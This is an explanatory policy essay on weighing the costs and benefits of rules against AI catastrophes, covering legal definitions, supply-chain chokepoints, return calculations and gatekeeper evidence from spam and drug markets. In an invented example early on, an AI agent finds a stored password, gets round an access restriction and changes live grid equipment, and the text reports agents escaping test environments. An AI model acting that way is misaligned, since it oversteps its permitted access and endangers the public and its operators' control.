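# Cost-effective regulation to prevent AI catastrophes while keeping beneficial AI legal

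## What regulators can act on, from chips to harm

Regulation to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophes targets a small number of very large harms that an AI system might cause or help someone cause, such as an engineered epidemic or the collapse of a power network. The same systems also write software, assist medical research and do much ordinary office work. Rules that reduce the danger can hinder this useful work, so regulators need to find rules that remove much of the danger while hindering little else.

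A regulatory lever is a specific legal duty, power or incentive that a public authority can apply at one point between the making of an AI system and any harm it causes. "Regulate AI" is too general to be a lever because it doesn't specify who must do what. Examples of levers include a duty on DNA manufacturers to check their customers, a power to halt the release of a model, and the prospect of a lawsuit.

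### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's legislature wrote the definition that US states now share. In the text of the state's 2025 law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

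- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. On a plain reading, the condition about oversight also oddly excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack if a criminal closely supervises the model, but not if the model carries out the same attack unsupervised.

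Researchers often use a far higher threshold for catastrophe than the law does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect around a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The legal threshold, which a regulator may have to apply, is closer to the scale of a bad industrial disaster.

### Accident and misuse

In this field, an accident is catastrophic harm that nobody intended, including harm from an AI system acting outside its developer's control. Misuse is catastrophic harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, makes a similar distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. The report also includes systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, which call for quite different policies.

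An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, could cause an accident. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means, calls on other software and other AIs, and acts directly on outside systems. Suppose an electricity company asks an agent to clear a backlog of faults in its control software. An access restriction blocks the quickest repair, so the agent finds a stored password, gets round the restriction and changes the settings on live equipment, causing transformers to fail across a region. This example is invented, but in 2026 agents broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems.

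One example of misuse is a person who wants to start an epidemic. He asks a model for help with steps that would otherwise need a trained virologist, orders synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier, makes the pathogen and releases it. Grey and Segerie worry that AI lets one motivated person do what used to take a team of experts.

The two pathways need different controls. The would-be poisoner has to buy things, so a supplier can ask who he is and refuse him, though he will then look for another supplier. In the power-grid case, the customer is an honest company, so an identity check would not have helped. Protection has to come from testing the agent, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Grey and Segerie stress that real cases can combine the two pathways. For instance, a thief might steal a model and then lose control of it.

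### Compute, weights and safety frameworks

Developers train a model by running calculations on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Legislators use it as a rough stand-in for capability. California and Illinois treat a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

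A model's weights are its internal numbers, stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. Small firms and academics gain a lot from them because they can study and adapt them freely, but the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, cut off a user or recall a faulty version. IISD, a sustainable development institute, says in its summary of the International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

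A safety framework is a developer's written account of which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Since each developer writes its own, a law that makes frameworks binding holds some companies to stronger promises than others.

### Who can see and stop what

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents to extract a network of about 9,700 organisations. They argue that firms specialise because it is efficient, and that specialisation makes other firms dependent on them. A chokepoint forms where a few firms control something that everyone else needs. Chokepoints are a weakness for industry but can be an opportunity for regulators, because a rule for a handful of firms reaches thousands of others. The map is densest around the big developers and misses private deals,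 so it is more reliable for the top of the chain than for the bottom. Roles in the supply chain also overlap. Some cloud companies train models themselves, so a duty to police cloud customers can fall on a firm that competes with them.

The chain starts with the chip companies. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds machines that the manufacturers need. A chip seller knows who bought its chips and how many, but not what the buyers will compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists measures that build on this knowledge: a registry of computing power, a record of each chip's successive owners, checks on buyers, and verification of a chip's location after sale. It also lists limits inside the hardware, such as a ceiling on computation, which go much further because they restrict what an honest owner can do. Chip controls mainly affect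 large training runs, which need thousands of chips, and do little to stop someone who only needs to use an existing model.

Cloud providers rent out chips by the hour. They know who the customer is and how large the job is, usually without seeing its content, and they can suspend the service. Heim and colleagues propose that providers secure the computers, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these companies also run finished models for customers, so the same duties could in principle apply there. It also reports an objection from another researcher, Alexander, that capable open-weight models make this kind of control partly obsolete because people can run them in far more places than a few large clouds.

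Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can do more than anyone else in the chain. They can test a model before release, delay the release, train the model to refuse certain requests and guard its weights against theft. When the model runs on their own servers, they can also read requests and close accounts. But they cannot easily tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone pretending to work in one.

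Regulators can also act on the businesses that build a model into a product or a workplace, which lawyers call deployers. Deployers decide what an agent can access or change. In the power-grid example, a deployer might have prevented the whole event by letting the agent read settings but not change them. But deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as Reed and colleagues note, and may not know how the model tends to fail. Users understand their own purposes best but know even less about the model's weaknesses. Commercial secrecy causes some of this ignorance, but openness would not cure all of it, because a risk can arise from the combination of several firms' products and appear only in use. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture, and that putting the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things it neither knows about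 nor controls.

Suppliers of physical materials are outside the AI industry. A company that makes DNA to order sees the genetic sequence and the delivery address, and it can decline the order. This makes it a gatekeeper, meaning a firm that is not the wrongdoer but can prevent the harm by refusing a product or service. It does not need to know whether the customer used AI, or which model, so refusing the order works equally well against someone using an open-weight model at home, but it does nothing against a purely digital attack.

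The last group regulators can act on is the defenders of likely targets, such as hospitals, electricity companies, public health agencies and the people who maintain widely used software. They tend to see an attack late, but they can still repair flaws, keep backups, detect outbreaks and stockpile vaccines. Most of these measures help whether the harm was an accident or a crime. Funding them is difficult because defenders pay to reduce a risk that others create.

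### Kinds of rule, from light to heavy

One way to rank rules is by how much lawful activity has to wait or stop because of them.

1. Disclosure obliges a company to publish information, such as its safety framework.
2. Reporting obliges it to tell an authority when something has gone wrong.
3. Testing puts the model, or the company's procedures, in front of an examiner. In the United States the government's own testing rests on agreements with developers: NIST, the federal standards agency, reported in 2026 that its AI centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models.
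4. Liability makes a company pay for harm that it should have prevented. It forbids nothing in advance.
5. Conditional access keeps a product legal but limits who can have it, for example to customers who prove their identity and purpose.
6. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Illinois has adopted a very mild relative. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027 without a disclosure statement on file and a paid fee.
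7. Prohibition forbids the activity outright.

The order is only approximate, since unlimited liability could worry a company more than a quick and predictable licence would. Legislators also combine the kinds. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block models, and that would override state AI laws. A regulator can also escalate gradually. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the AI market, the regulator can move from requests for voluntary pledges through public warnings, compulsory disclosure and audits to fines. In one mode, it must wait three months before repeating a request for pledges and ten before repeating a fine.

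*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a respectable case for starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But an honest report doesn't make a dangerous model safer unless someone who reads the report can act on it.

A general ban on advanced AI would be too broad, because it would stop the far more numerous good uses along with the harmful ones. The California legislature's findings list medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits it hopes to keep. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one request in ten million belongs to a plan for mass murder. A ban would block all ten million, while a DNA company that refuses one order may defeat the same plan without affecting the other 9,999,999 requests. A ban in one country would also leave downloaded weights in circulation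 and foreign developers at work, while depriving defenders at home of a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

The argument for a ban is strongest for people who expect a disaster from which humanity could not recover, because nobody could learn from it and write a better rule. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how likely such a disaster is and how much of the risk narrower measures could remove. Narrow prohibitions are easier to justify. For example, a ban on making a particular pathogen without authorisation would burden almost nobody.

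### The rules in December 2026

Five regimes come up repeatedly in this field, though only the European and Californian laws are already in effect.

- The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the EU's AI Office has had power to enforce those duties since August 2026.
- California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
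- New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with faster incident reports, from 1 January 2027.
- Illinois, the third state to act, adds yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain; the act takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later.
- The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that six US companies signed, and which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

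All four laws put their main duties for preventing catastrophic harm on the companies that train the models. Any duties on chip sellers, cloud providers, DNA manufacturers or those who defend likely targets have to come from other rules.

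## How to estimate the return on a rule

A duty on DNA manufacturers and a duty on model developers prevent different harms and burden different people, so a regulator needs a common scale to compare them. The usual scale is a rule's return, which is the expected harm it prevents divided by its total cost. A return of 3 means the rule is expected to prevent three dollars of harm for each dollar it costs. A rule with a return below 1 costs more than it is expected to save.

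### The calculation

The harm that a rule prevents in an average year is the product of six numbers:

harm prevented = probability × loss × coverage × compliance × share stopped × (1 − displacement)

- Probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year without the rule.
- Loss is the damage it would do in dollars, including a value for lives.
- Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that passes through firms under the rule.
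- Compliance is the share of that covered activity in which firms do what the rule requires.
- Share stopped is the proportion of attempts that a complying firm catches.
- Displacement is the share of blocked attempts that succeed by another route, such as a supplier abroad.

The cost has three parts: what firms spend on compliance, what the government spends on administration, and the value of the legitimate work that the rule delays or stops. The third is easy to forget because nobody is billed for it. It includes the losses to a vaccine researcher whose order waits three weeks and to everyone who would have used a product that a small firm decided not to build.

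Suppose that a rule makes the suppliers of a dangerous material check their customers. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Term | Value | Expected yearly harm after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × loss | 0.2% × $100 billion | $200 million |
| Coverage | 0.8 | $160 million |
| Compliance | 0.9 | $144 million |
| Share stopped | 0.7 | $101 million |
| 1 − displacement | 0.6 | $60 million |

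The rule costs $30 million a year: $12 million for firms' paperwork, $3 million for the regulator and $15 million in delayed research. It prevents about $60 million of harm, so its return is about 2.

The rule would leave 70% of the expected harm in place, even though each term looks respectable on its own. Even a check that caught every covered attempt would prevent only 43% of the harm, because some suppliers are exempt or careless and some customers go elsewhere. A regulator in this position might prevent more harm by extending the rule to exempt suppliers than by improving the check. That would raise coverage and probably also reduce displacement, since refused customers would have fewer places to go.

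Multiplying the terms assumes they are independent, which often overstates the return. A capable attacker will look for a careless supplier, so the attempts the rule stops may come mostly from people who would have failed anyway. Displacement is less of a problem for accidents, because an honest company isn't trying to evade the rule, and the danger moves only if business shifts to a developer the rule doesn't cover. Studies of real markets give some idea of displacement, and a European cost-benefit study has tried to price DNA screening, but for most AI measures several of the terms are guesses.

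### When nobody knows the probability

The probability of the catastrophe is usually the least reliable estimate. In break-even analysis, the regulator doesn't have to guess it, but sets the return at 1 and works out how likely the catastrophe would have to be. In the example, $30 million divided by 30% of $100 billion gives a yearly probability of about 0.1%, or once in a thousand years.

This question is much easier to settle. An adviser who puts the probability at 0.2% and one who puts it at 2% may never agree on the figure, but both should support the rule. Only someone who believes the probability is below 0.1% has a reason to oppose the rule on these grounds. If informed estimates fall on both sides of 0.1%, this method can't settle whether to adopt the rule, but it does show that the probability is worth researching.

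The same break-even calculation works for the other terms. At a probability of 0.2%, the invented rule still breaks even if displacement rises from 40% to 70%. The result is far more sensitive to the size of the disaster. For a loss of $1 billion, the amount in California's legal definition of a catastrophe, the break-even probability is about 10% a year. So a rule that is well worth its cost against an epidemic could cost more than it saves against an event that only just meets that definition.

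### The next step of stringency

The regulator should judge a stricter version of a rule by the extra harm it prevents and its extra cost, not by its average return. Suppose the regulator could tighten the customer check so that it stops 80% of covered attempts instead of 70%, for another $20 million a year. The stricter rule would prevent about $69 million of harm and cost $50 million, a return of 1.4. But the extra $20 million would prevent less than $9 million of extra harm, so the regulator should keep the original rule.

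Returns often diminish like this because simple checks catch the obvious cases, and each further check catches fewer attackers while delaying more honest customers. Occasionally returns increase instead. If attackers can easily find the one supplier who doesn't check, a rule covering half the suppliers may achieve almost nothing, and most of the benefit may come from raising coverage from 90% to 100%.

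### How much prevention could pass the test

Two economic analyses apply this kind of arithmetic to global disasters. Both use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance of one in the next century, or 1.85% per decade. They put the cost of the package below $400 billion over ten years and judge that it would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each of 330 million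 Americans would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in such an event, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million and discounting by 7% a year for ten years gives a benefit of $646 billion.

Those cautious assumptions give a return of about 1.6. With the preferred estimates (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the return is over 20. Counting only Americans alive today would reduce the $646 billion by about a fifth, but it would still exceed the cost.

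Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, looks at AI alone. He values a life at $10 million, so an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. As a comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, whose mortality risk was about 0.3%. His baseline makes four main assumptions:

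- there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and the danger comes once, in about ten years;
- spending can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year of the decade on reducing the risk. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure falls to 5.9%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

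The zeros come from testing whether the first dollar of spending is worthwhile. Jones multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of the lives at stake as a multiple of yearly income. Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and in the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the government should spend nothing. An ordinary disagreement among experts about the risk is therefore enough to move the result from almost a sixth of national income to zero.

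*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large number with a different model. Even with AI experts' lowest risk estimates, it finds that society would be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk completely. No actual policy would remove all of the risk.

This makes a strong case that governments spend too little on prevention, but a much weaker case for any particular AI rule. In Shulman and Thornley's package, most of the money goes to biological defences, and up to $10 billion goes to research on AI safety and governance. Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead regardless, so his model leaves out the value of useful work that a rule might delay. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, and in Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP removes anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk.

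### Guesses, extreme losses and irreversible harm

The obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 10%, while forecasters in a large tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Shulman and Thornley concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three risks they consider, and that slight changes in wording led machine learning researchers to give implausibly different answers in an earlier survey.

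For pandemics, they avoid having to forecast something unprecedented by using the historical record. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Reducing that risk by only a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. This break-even argument supports rules on biology, including those that also obstruct AI-assisted attacks, but there is no comparable record for a model that escapes its developer's control.

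Extreme losses can also dominate the estimate. Adding a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $100 trillion disaster to the invented example raises the expected yearly loss from $200 million to $1.2 billion. Five-sixths of the case for the rule would then depend on a number that nobody can check, and almost any rule could pass if its supporters imagined a large enough disaster. Counting all possible future people makes this problem worse. Shulman and Thornley say that the argument from future people "overshoots", since it would justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule reductions in risk, and they doubt that voters would accept those sacrifices. A sensible precaution is to give the return both with and without the extreme disaster, because a rule that passes without it has much stronger support.

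The estimate should still include the extreme case, because some harms are irreversible and an ordinary expected-value sum undervalues the chance to learn first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model's weights is worth $500 million to users but carries a 1% chance of causing $40 billion of harm. The expected harm is $400 million, so the ordinary sum favors release by $100 million. Suppose also that a few months of testing would cost $20 million in delay and reliably reveal whether the model is dangerous. Testing first and releasing the model only if it is safe has an expected value of $475 million. The developer can't get the same benefit by releasing now and correcting a mistake later, because it can't recall downloaded weights.

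Jones cites a 2024 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports the general point that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harms are irreversible. But delay is only worthwhile if somebody uses the time to learn something. Delay can also cause permanent losses, for instance when patients die before a treatment arrives.

### What experts expect to work

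Where data are missing, researchers ask experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 of them about 27 measures that AI developers could take. For each measure, the experts said whether they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Three measures came out on top:

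- reporting incidents and sharing security information, with 70–91% agreement depending on the risk;
- risk assessments before release, with 70–86%;
- outside audits before release, with 62–87%.

Protection for whistleblowers also did well, at 66–75%. For every measure, at least 91% of the experts thought it was technically feasible.

Even if 91% of experts agree that a measure reduces risk, they might all think the reduction is small. Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. This sets compliance in the formula close to 1, but a real regulator has to worry about compliance. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. The survey listed only measures for AI developers, so the experts couldn't rank DNA screening or chip controls above them.

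In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts for the probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave one set of answers for business as usual and another for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical, cost-effective efforts by companies and governments to reduce the risks.

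| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

At face value, the first line's fall of 9.5 percentage points over five years is nearly 2 points a year. With a loss of $100 billion, that comes to about $1.9 billion of harm prevented annually. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations undefined to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The result suggests that experts think the danger is partly avoidable, but it doesn't show which bill a legislator should pass.

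The levels are doubtful as well. In forecasting tournaments, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.01–0.35%. Their definitions of catastrophe were much stricter (800 million deaths in one case), which explains some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

Both surveys are evidence about expert opinion, which is useful for choosing what to study. They don't show the return on any measure, because neither collected data on costs or effects.

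### From capability scores to expected harm

Developers do have one kind of hard data, their models' scores on tests of dangerous skills. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert those scores into expected harm, so that one minimum standard could apply to every company. The companies' current thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to added harm, OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

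For each type of attack, the method multiplies the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. The difference between the results with and without AI is the harm that AI adds. A final multiplier reflects how the company releases the model. It is 1 for public access, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and can be higher for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

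The main test score comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of its ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two of ten and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a publicly available model at Mythos Preview's level would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. They compare this with a reference line of $1 billion, taken from the Californian and New York laws. A company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to get below that line.

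The paper presents the $67.9 billion as an illustration, because it depends on an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own guesses. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, ordinary malware and similar low-skill crime, so the 32-step test contributes less to it than one might expect. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the low-skill harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The laws' $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly sum of many small ones.

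The comparison with the reference line holds up. The estimate for public access to such a model stays above $1 billion even if all cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, and even if defenders neutralise the low-skill attacks completely. For vetted access, the answer depends on how well the vetting works, which outsiders would have to audit. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't rely on the dollar figures. Extra safeguards would begin once a model completes the simulated attack at a rate clearly above zero, within a fixed computing budget.

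The estimate for biological weapons stops short of a number. An attacker has to get through every stage, from planning to release, and current tests mostly cover the early ones, where information is the main obstacle. If AI doubled the chance of successful planning but left the laboratory work just as hard, the overall risk would only double, from a level nobody has measured.

### What rules cost firms

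Officials usually estimate compliance costs by counting hours of work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines two such estimates. California's economists estimated that a new privacy risk assessment would take each firm 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. The US Commerce Department estimated that a reporting rule for advanced models, proposed under President Biden, would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each.

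Three industry groups objected that the federal figure was far too low. Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the same burden by playing a compliance officer, and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He suspects that officials systematically underestimate such burdens, but one of the three estimates was below the official figure, and a language model's guess is weak evidence of what firms spend. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that one official estimate of paperwork burden was up to $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

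The number of firms affects the total cost far more than the dispute over hours does. If all 15 companies needed the highest figure of 1,140 hours, at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, the federal rule would cost about $1.7 million a year. California's privacy assessment costs much less per firm, but it applies to between 13,000 and 52,000 firms, so it costs $89–354 million in the first year.

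Compliance cost estimates for frontier developers are low, even those from critics. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* uses language models to estimate that complying with the RAISE Act would take each company 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At the same lawyer's wage, the upper figure is about $283,000. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), which recommended stricter duties, estimated that the heaviest version of the European rules then under discussion would cost 0.07–1.34% of the total investment in a model.

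Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025) estimates a cost of $2–6 million per firm over a decade for a broader bill, which would have covered any automated system making consequential decisions, possibly including spreadsheets. That estimate also came from language models, and Rinehart's long-run totals need checking. His earlier article uses official numbers to put the ten-year cost of the privacy assessment at $4–7 billion, but those numbers ($207 million in the first year and $31–62 million in each later year) add up to less than $0.8 billion.

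All these figures cover only the cost of compliance. They exclude the harm from delay, such as when a medical tool reaches hospitals three months late. That omission probably matters little for a disclosure rule, but for a power to block a model, the harm from delay could exceed the cost of compliance.

### Who has to do the sum

In the United States, federal agencies already analyse the costs and benefits of their major rules, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the results. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) argues that this process misses catastrophic risks because it starts only when an agency proposes a rule. If no agency proposes one, nobody has to calculate the cost of doing nothing, even though a government is more likely to make a catastrophe worse by failing to act than by acting. A voluntary promise, such as the White House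 accord, doesn't trigger the analysis either, because it isn't a proposed rule.

Agencies have limited staff and set their priorities in response to courts, Congress, the White House and the latest emergency. None of these pressures reliably directs them towards the largest risks. Livermore calls it a caricature to say that agencies naturally want to regulate as much as they can and so need a check only against excess.

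His remedy is a regular government-wide review, led by OIRA, that would look for catastrophic risks and apply cost-benefit analysis to possible responses, including research subsidies and new laws. The review has precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to act where the benefits seemed to justify it, and under Barack Obama it had agencies search their existing rules for ones worth revising. OIRA would need more money and staff, and where agencies lack the legal authority to act, it could only recommend that Congress grant that authority.

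## How to find the points where control is cheapest

A regulator could place a duty on any of thousands of firms in the chain from chip manufacturing to an AI catastrophe, but for most of them nobody has the data to compare the duty's benefits with its costs. Two ideas from law and economics help narrow the choice. Studies of spam and illegal drugs have since tested similar controls against people trying hard to evade them.

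### The cheapest avoider and the gatekeeper

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. The law should therefore put the burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, even if somebody else seems more to blame.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the expected harm from the AI agent that damages a power grid is $10 million. The electricity company could prevent it for $50,000 by making an engineer approve every change to live equipment. The developer would have to spend $5 million on further training, and the region's hospitals and factories would have to spend $200 million on generators. The duty belongs with the electricity company because it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

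That answer assumes the company knows that agents sometimes look for stored passwords. If it doesn't, its costs include finding out. The developer may already know and could warn every customer for almost nothing. The cheapest arrangement may therefore be to give each party a small duty, with the developer warning customers and the electricity company limiting access.

For misuse, the cheapest avoider is the criminal, who only has to refrain. But punishment can't deter someone who expects to die in the attack, and no fine would pay for an epidemic. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should rely on gatekeepers instead. He set four conditions:

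- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter it;
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in;
- gatekeepers can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else is selling;
- legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Catastrophic misuse easily meets the condition about penalties. Reliability is much harder to achieve, because a refused customer can usually try another supplier.

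### What happened when spammers lost their banks

To sell goods through spam email, a seller also needs a domain name, a web server, a bank that accepts card payments and somebody to ship the goods. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), studied which of these would be hardest for the seller to replace. Over three months, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam. They also made more than 100 purchases from the shops behind the links, which sold medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software.

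Banks were harder for sellers to replace than domain registrars or web hosts. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks in that time, only one bank was new to the study. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but there were roughly 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain cost less than a dollar in bulk. Web hosting was just as easy to replace.

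Hardly anyone was cutting off payments at the time, so the value of doing so was still a prediction. Then brand owners began making test purchases, tracing the bank that received the payment and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years through 676 attempted purchases of medicines and pirated software.

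Judging by what happened after networks stopped using a merchant account, complaints mostly made sellers switch banks. For the 48 accounts that had drawn complaints, the network's next sale went through a different bank 69% of the time, and in 21% of cases the researchers never managed to buy from that network again. But accounts also close for ordinary reasons, and the researchers never managed to buy again in 18% of the 185 cases where the account had drawn no complaint.

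Complaints appeared to disrupt sales of pirated software but made no visible difference to sales of medicines. The researchers couldn't buy software again in 6 of the 16 cases where an account had drawn a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 where none had. For medicines, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141. These numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because the seller had spotted an investigator. But one participant in the sellers' own forums reported that all the pirated-software networks had closed, which supports the result for software.

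McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistence. One large software company complained about every network and every new account, until even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take the business. Only the brand owner could complain, so two networks survived by dropping that company's products and selling other firms' pirated software.

Medicine sellers adapted because the campaign against them was less consistent and their trade more profitable. Some demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, which also put off real customers; one person in the trade said only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment firms that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Even so, the campaign was cheap for what it achieved. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while a seller who lost an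 account could lose more than $1 million that the bank was withholding.

### How quickly a drug market recovered

Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold remedies. Making either chemical requires a large industrial plant, and *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* (Correctional News) reported that there were only nine in the world. In mid-1995 the US government shut down suppliers that were diverting these chemicals to illegal laboratories. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the shutdown.

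| Measure | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |

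The study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The shutdown kept many people out of hospital, but demand remained and new suppliers met it.

Nobody knows whether gatekeepers would lose control over a would-be mass murderer as fast. He doesn't bring a market of paying customers, so fewer suppliers have a reason to seek him out. But he may need to find a careless seller only once, while a drug dealer needs a steady supply.

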